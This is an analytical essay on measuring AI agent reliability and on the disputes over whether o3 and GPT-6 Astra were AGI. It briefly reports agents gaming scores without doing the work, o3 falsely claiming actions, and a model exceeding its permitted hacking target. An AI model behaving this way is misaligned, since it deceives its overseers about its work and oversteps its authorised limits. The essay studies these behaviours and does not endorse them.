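Real mistakes are often not independent. Suppose an agent doing 100-step jobs misreads one job in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but does the other 99 perfectly. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it finishes 99% of jobs instead of the 37% expected if its mistakes were independent. Clustered mistakes therefore let an agent finish more long jobs, but they can also make agents less useful for checking each other. Two checkers that each miss 10% of mistakes would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying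 their separate reliabilities gave the wrong answer.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. Xing and Lin (2025) warn in *Looking Forward* that a small misinterpretation at the start of a long task can grow without the user noticing. If any single mistake ruins the job, the later mistakes don't lower the success rate, but they make the damage larger and harder to repair.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are never fixed. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps, but a check after each step catches and fixes nine in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting mistake, and the agent finishes 90% of 100-step jobs, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. If instead a perfect test after every ten steps lets the agent redo a faulty block once, it finishes 91% of jobs for about 10% more work. If the test comes only at the end and the agent can redo the whole job once,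 it finishes 60% for 63% more work. Xing and Lin recommend such checkpoints, along with backup systems, but note that both use a lot of computing power and energy. They suggest checking more when the stakes are high and less when they are low.

### One success or eight in a row

Researchers who run a system several times on the same task can report how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, or how often all k succeed, called pass^k. If a system succeeds on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and about a 17% chance of succeeding all eight times. To have a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times, it would have to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts.

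Pass@k suits a search for new drug candidates, where bad ideas can be thrown away, while pass^k is closer to what an airline needs if it lets an agent decide refunds.

Two systems can both get 90% of attempts right but fail in different ways. A "patchy" system always fails the same 10% of tasks and always succeeds at the rest, while an "unsteady" system has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task.

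| | Patchy system | Unsteady system |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average chance of eight successes in a row | 90% | 43% |
| Accuracy by majority vote of three attempts | 90% | 97% |
| Accuracy by majority vote of five attempts | 90% | 99% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts helps the unsteady system a great deal, but it doesn't help the patchy one, which repeats its mistakes. Voting also requires comparable answers, such as a number or a yes, so it doesn't work for essays or for actions already taken, such as paying a refund.

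How many tasks a system can do depends on how reliably it must succeed at each one, and the unsteady system is an extreme case. Out of 100 tasks, it can do all 100 if the required success rate is 85% and none if it is 95%, while the patchy system can do 90 either way.

Real agents fail at some tasks every time and at others only sometimes. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, normally runs each of its test tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. This suggests that much of GPT-5's failure was concentrated on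 particular tasks, and more attempts would not have fixed it.

### The Princeton study of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from ability. It draws four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people and engineers don't settle for an average success rate. It then proposes twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

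| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Actions used | whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Order of actions | whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
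| | Environment | the same ratio when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | the same ratio when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | both of these together, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
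| Safety | Compliance | the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | how mild the consequences are when it does break one |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the agent always or never completes scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the patchy system would score 1 and the unsteady one 0.64. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

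Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

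Every agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the formats of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over the two years of releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Models from all three companies were similarly reliable, so no developer seems to have found a solution the others lack.

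Results differed widely between metrics. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures. The newest models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

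Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also be part of the reason. A weak model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, while a stronger one that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04. The stronger model is more useful, and it is partway from never solving the task to always solving it. Consistency could therefore have stayed flat partly because models were learning to solve new tasks some of the time. This effect can't explain the models' sensitivity to wording, because Rabanser and colleagues measured that as a share of each model's normal accuracy.

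So reliability did not rise as fast as capability in this study, though the size of the gap depends on how the researchers chose and weighted their metrics. They acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that the results might have been different with other software around the models. The study does not include Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

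Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. At any accuracy below 100%, two models with the same score can fail in very different ways. The objection is stronger for easy tasks, on which the best models now score close to 100%, than for the long and varied tasks in GAIA.

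They also say that consistency isn't always desirable. Programmers who run an agent automatically on every change to their code want the same result from the same input, but someone who asks for ideas doesn't want the same ten every time. An agent that varies its route may find a better one, or get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent, and a model in training has to explore in order to learn. A reliability requirement for AGI should therefore cover whether results are good, not whether they are identical.

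### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures how an AI agent's reliability varies with the length of a task. It times skilled people on each task, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are measured in the time a person needs, and the agent usually spends much less time working. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

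According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and that the best models had nearly saturated the suite. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

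The 80% horizon is much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio has not improved much since. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted curves to METR's newer data for ten leading models, and nine of them had an 80% horizon no longer than about a quarter of the 50% one. If that holds for Opus 4.6, which can do 12-hour tasks half the time, it is 80% reliable only on tasks of about three hours or less.

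Both horizons have grown at about the same rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time of METR's trend since 2023 at about 129 days and notes that one horizon has stayed a roughly constant multiple of the other. It also notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, gave no 80% figure. The trend means that the models have become more reliable at any given task, but are as unreliable as before on tasks at the edge of their ability. People who say reliability is improving fast and people who say it isn't improving may both be describing this trend.

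In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the excitement over Mythos because 50% is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. He wanted results at 95% or 99%. METR replies to such requests that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble the others. That is a reasonable guess about how fast the 99% horizon grows, but it doesn't establish the horizon's length, which Marcus wanted to know.

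Time horizons are measured in human completion times, which also need careful interpretation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

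METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, adding longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that take judgement than at coding.

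### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a way to estimate the horizons that METR can't measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Success then declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

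S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't imply being able to do two.

The model gives a horizon for any success rate p. It is T₅₀ multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5).

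| Required success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the 50% one | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 1 minute |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks requiring a day and a half of work can thus handle only ten-minute tasks with the reliability that many employers would want. Ord also estimated that if the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first found, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a faster doubling time of 129 days, the delay would be a little over two years.

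In 2025 a model that assumes a constant failure rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord judged the fit by eye and called the evidence suggestive. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the difference is within the margin of error. The model didn't fit the results for human testers, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or the more able testers may have raised the average on long tasks.

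Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Zhao quotes him as concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This sounds like good news for reliability, but for a fixed 50% horizon it is bad news, because more of the failures then come early and affect short tasks too. A common formula for a changing failure rate is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the timescale and κ (kappa) the shape. When κ is 1, this is Ord's original model, and when it is below 1, the failure rate falls over time. Zhao cites fits in which κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. The 99% horizon would then be between about 1/110 and 1/1,160 of the 50% one. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, that is between six and a half minutes and 37 seconds.

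Zhao argues that the curve can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose agents have a constant failure rate on every task, but with a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Average success is 36% at 8 hours. If all tasks had the same constant rate, it would drop to 13% at 16 hours. Instead it drops only to 25%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

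Zhao therefore used repeated runs, which show how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. They gave no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For the five best models in METR's older data, they suggested that failure rates rise, though only under assumptions that the data can't confirm. Zhao admits that the tasks' difficulty for AI might instead increase faster than the time people need to do them. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

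Ord's 1/69 is therefore best treated as a rough and possibly optimistic guide. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon on long tasks, and models that give similar horizons at 50% can differ more than tenfold at 99%.

### Whether outside checking counts

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and people can know it is correct without trusting Claude's reliability. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it passed that check. Claude may have made thousands of mistakes on the way, but none can have survived into the finished proof. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People don't have to read even the shorter version to trust it, but they do have to confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the one they meant.

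With a perfect checker, a model needs only one successful attempt to give a reliable answer. If a model finds a valid proof on 1% of attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average, and 300 attempts will produce a proof about 95% of the time. The user sees only the attempt that passed, so the model's error rate affects how many attempts are needed but not whether the user can trust the result.

The checker has to be very good, however, especially when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, only about one accepted answer in 400 is wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, about half the accepted answers are wrong, because the model gives 99 wrong answers for every right one. Metavert reports an example from METR's own tests. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours that automatic scoring had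 counted as successes, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, mostly because agents had found ways to get the score without doing the work.

It seems fair for a definition of AGI to give a system credit for reliability it gains from a checker if the checker is part of the system, or if the model decides for itself to use one. People don't think less of an accountant who uses a spreadsheet to catch mistakes, or of a mathematician who checks a proof in Lean. But when a model uses Lean, the credit belongs to the two together, and only for work that Lean can check. If a person had to spot the errors and tell the model to try again, the person supplied some of the reliability.

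Pan and colleagues are stricter, and count a right answer as a failure if it follows from invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or asks for help. Their demand for valid reasoning is unnecessary for a formal proof, because the finished proof is the reasoning that matters and Lean has checked it. It makes more sense for medical or legal advice. A doctor can't wait to see whether a diagnosis was right before acting on it, and sound reasoning is often the best evidence available.

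Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

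Developers can train models by trial and error far more easily when a computer can mark the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Naam makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside OpenAI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. This is a reason not to apply METR's measurements to a whole job, though they may still be accurate for METR's own tasks.

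When there is no automatic way to check an AI's work, mistakes reach the user and are hard to count, because someone has to judge each result by hand and experts may disagree. Published reliability figures therefore come mostly from the kinds of work in which AI is most reliable, and anyone who treats them as a measure of AI in general will probably be too optimistic.

### Choosing a number

No single percentage would suit every task. METR's human testers were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, yet they failed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. They worked quickly and on unfamiliar projects, so they would presumably do better in their own jobs. Even so, requiring 99% success on day-long tasks would demand much more than they achieved. On software tasks like METR's, the best models may already meet Marcus's standard of reliability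 comparable to humans'.

The human standard is far higher on short, easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. A reliability requirement based on human performance would therefore be strictest on the simplest tasks, where critics also find AI's mistakes hardest to excuse.

Rabanser and colleagues would require more reliability from an agent that has more freedom to act. They consider an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest unacceptable on its own, though it can be a good assistant because a person reviews its work. The required reliability also depends on the consequences of failure. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a far stricter standard than an employer would set for a human or AI office worker.

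Testers also have to be able to verify that a system meets the required level of reliability. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure. For 99.9%, it takes about 3,000. Repeating the same few tasks doesn't count, because a system that fails on other tasks could still pass those every time. METR's suite has 228 tasks, so even a perfect score could not establish 99% reliability at that level of confidence.

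A usable requirement might be that the system must answer at least 95% of a large set of new questions correctly in all eight attempts, with the wording changed each time. The questions would be ones that nearly all competent adults get right. On longer tasks, the system would have to do at least as well as experienced people with the same tools and information. The 95% threshold and the number of attempts are arbitrary, and a stricter critic could raise them. But two people who disagreed about whether a system was an AGI could get the same answer by running this test, whereas they could still disagree about whether the system was "reliable".

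## The dispute over OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Nobody applied a test like that in the two best-known disputes over whether a particular model was an AGI, which concerned OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Both began when somebody declared AGI within days of the model's release without giving a definition others could check. Critics replied with whatever results they had.

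### Cowen's claim about o3

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. The economist Tyler Cowen called it "AGI, seriously" the same day and proposed the date as "AGI Day". Marcus replied a day later in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* that Cowen had ignored every existing definition in favour of "I know it when I see it". He accused Cowen, a professor with a popular blog, of praising AI to gain influence, but did not identify any financial stake Cowen had in OpenAI.

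In a follow-up on 17 April, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, and that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI. He conceded that it "doesn't get everything right" and that people could trick it, typically with questions that are simple for humans.

Cowen and Marcus agreed that o3 did some hard things very well and failed some easy ones, but they disagreed about whether the easy failures counted against calling it AGI. Cowen's defence rests on how well o3 performs, since he argues that it beats people at many things, whereas Agüera y Arcas would call even a bad system AGI if it were broad enough.

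### How o3 did on easy tasks

Within minutes of o3's release, Colin Fraser, a persistent LLM sceptic, posted examples of it getting sums wrong. He then tested it more systematically on addition, and it got about 87% of the sums right. Marcus describes the problems as "largish two digit integers", which probably means pairs of long numbers, since two-digit numbers aren't large. Marcus doesn't report how long the numbers were, how many sums Fraser set or whether o3 could use a calculator, any of which could change the result a great deal.

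At 87% accuracy, o3 got about one sum in eight wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get ten sums in a row right only about a quarter of the time. Marcus called this accuracy far inferior to that of the many programs that would score 100%. That is true, but the comparison applies the calculator standard again, and people make mistakes in long sums too. The result is stronger evidence that o3 was too unreliable to do bookkeeping alone than that it lacked general intelligence.

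Transluce, a company that studies how LLMs reason, published a long series of examples on the day of o3's release. Marcus summarises them as "disturbing patterns of hallucination and gaslighting", and they included actions that o3 falsely claimed to have taken. For anyone who wants to delegate work, this is a more serious fault than bad arithmetic, because users can check a sum but usually rely on an agent's report that it has done a task. The examples don't show how often the fault occurred.

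ARC Prize published its results for o3 on 22 April. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, o3 scored about 3% at its medium setting, while ordinary people averaged 60%. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 53% at the medium setting. At its high setting, o3 often returned no answer, so ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard.

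Of all these results, the ARC-AGI-2 score was the strongest evidence against Cowen's claim. A model that gets 87% of its sums right can add, though unreliably, but one that solves 3% of a set of puzzles mostly can't do them, so the score shows a gap in ability as well as reliability. Somebody who shares Agüera y Arcas's view could still answer that a model with a wide range of abilities is general despite one gap, just as a person who is hopeless at visual puzzles can be generally intelligent. But Cowen had claimed that o3 beat people "pretty much across the board", and it plainly didn't beat them on these puzzles.

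### Marcus's reply to Cowen

Marcus objected mainly to how Cowen had argued. He thought a serious scholar would have considered the classic definition, roughly that an AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can, and then either applied it or argued against it. He also pointed out that Cowen hadn't explained why o3 met his personal standard when earlier models had not.

Both complaints are fair. The second is especially useful because it applies to any announcement that ties AGI to one product. GPT-4 had probably already met the standard if the standard is breadth, and anyone announcing AGI by a higher standard should be able to specify it. A good part of the essay is about Cowen's character, and that part is less convincing.

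Marcus explained o3's unevenness by calling LLMs "pointillistic", meaning that they do well when a question closely resembles their training data and often fail when it differs subtly, so success depends on details that a user can't see. Mollick called o3 "jagged AGI", which describes the same unevenness but doesn't assume Marcus's explanation. If Marcus is right, models should do worst in environments they have never seen, and the ARC-AGI tests have since given some evidence on this.

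The table shows the scores of OpenAI's models on the three tests. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2. ddxgz relays ARC Prize's figure for GPT-5.5 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, except for the lower of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize published.

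| Test | o3 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 53% | – | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | – | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | – | 0.43% | 7.8% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

By September 2026, less than a year and a half after the dispute over o3, ARC-AGI-2 was close to useless for telling models apart. It was the test that had counted most heavily against o3, and anybody who had cited it as proof that LLMs were far from AGI now needed another argument. This doesn't make Cowen right about o3, which scored 3% on the test.

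### What Brockman and Huang claimed for Astra

At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and said, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report in which he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified and added, "I think we're there." AGI Society gives the remark as "For me personally, I do think we're there" and cites an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, but the interview transcript doesn't contain that sentence, so it probably comes from the briefing.

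When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Because the Microsoft clause was gone, he could say that AGI had arrived without having to prove it.

Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the real question is whether a system operates as you would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He didn't think it mattered whether the system stores memories in its own parameters or in written notes. But he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model,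 Astra or the next one.

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, the phrase doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. He had described a minimum level of ability at computer tasks in the spring, which would have been a much clearer test.

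OpenAI as a company was more careful. Its launch announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but doesn't claim it is an AGI. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's qualifications. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and would soon have 400,000 more. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang did not define AGI. In March he had accepted a definition from Lex Fridman, although Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers would agree with it.

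Both men stood to gain from the claim. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's sells the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, so Huang's post doesn't seem to have moved them much, but Roytburg reports that CoreWeave, whose business depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The men's financial interests are a reason to want a definition and evidence, neither of which Huang offered, but they don't make the claim false. According to TechSpot, Huang had called AGI a senseless milestone on an earnings call shortly before his post.

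### Astra's results

OpenAI's announcement gives scores on dozens of tests. Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks with several steps in different programs, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for Sol and 31.4% for the best previous score in OpenAI's table.

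These scores fall as the tasks become more like ordinary office work, whereas a person who can solve research-level mathematics problems can usually also update a customer's record and send the right email. AutomationBench may be harder than it sounds, and OpenAI gives no human score for comparison, but a score of 41.4% is hard to reconcile with Brockman's minimum level of ability.

In its announcement, OpenAI reports the highest score that Astra reached at any setting for how long it reasons, so the figures show Astra at its best. The 72.6% score on OSWorld includes partial credit, so Astra may have fully completed a smaller share of the tasks.

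On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on 88.0% of single attempts and solved 99.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts. OpenAI doesn't report the share of tasks that Astra solved all four times. If repeated attempts at a task are independent, that share must be between about 60% and 84%. Astra's score on the same test could therefore be 99.2% or at most about 84%, depending on whether a task counts as solved after one success in four attempts or only after four.

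Other results suggest that Astra is more dependable than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The hallucination rate on OpenAI's own test fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

Astra's hallucination rate was much higher on Artificial Analysis's own test of factual recall. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a rate of 51%, down from Sol's 92%. This means that when Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. If this figure and its net score of 44 come from the same run, Astra got about 63% of all the questions right and 19% wrong. That is a big improvement over Sol, but a professional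 who was confidently wrong about one question in five would soon lose clients.

Astra was not clearly the best model overall either. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Marcus's question to Cowen applies here too. If Astra's general ability makes it an AGI, the model it replaced and its main rival probably are as well, and September 2026 doesn't mark the arrival of AGI.

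### The two harnesses

People who thought Astra was an AGI relied most on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, and much of the argument was about which to believe.

The model was the same in both cases, but the harnesses differed in what they let it remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The other harness, the "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI built for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when a game gets long.

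It is as if one chess player could remember all their thinking since the first move, while another forgot it after each move and had only a notepad. The second player might be just as clever but would have to work out many things again. Astra's costs are consistent with this. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

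The adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, compared with a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at maximum reasoning. Its scores with the adapter stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, which is some evidence that the high score wasn't luck.

The adapter relies on documented features that any OpenAI customer can use, according to The Next Web, and ARC Prize has published the code it uses for testing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* makes the adapter sound more suspicious than it was by describing it as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. The effect also isn't limited to Astra. Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Anyone who considers a score of 99.9% proof of AGI would have to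 explain why Claude's result wasn't.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% was misleading because Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is a stricter condition than it sets for people.

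ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra needed on each level with the median among people who finished it, using results from about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even successful models to need far more trial and error than people. The result is also hard to reconcile with Marcus's account of LLMs, since the games were new to Astra and a system that only blended old examples should have done badly.

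### Why a full score would not prove AGI

Before anyone came close to solving ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as a kind of alarm. François Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, but ARC Prize said at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI had been reached.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test this on one kind of skill. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal. Office work has few of these features. A colleague can change a request halfway through, two managers can want different things, and it can be unclear when the work is finished. ARC Prize therefore called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards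 generalization" but did not claim that Astra was an AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Critics treated o3's 3% as evidence against AGI but wouldn't accept Astra's 99.9% as evidence for it. This difference is mostly justified, though it might seem like a double standard. If an AGI has to be able to do whatever ordinary people can do, failing one such task is enough to show that a system falls short, but a system that passes one could still fail any of thousands of others. A pass should still count as some evidence for AGI because it removes a reason for doubt, and critics who simply replace each solved test with a new one ought to say what result would change their minds.

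### The published verdicts

AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, published its assessment a week after the launch. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. For some of these tests, including the Turing test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and for others it had no direct results for Astra.

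It also warned against giving one model credit for another's work. A more capable internal model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof that Astra formalised and verified. Brockman and Huang's claim was about Astra, so the proof itself can't support it.

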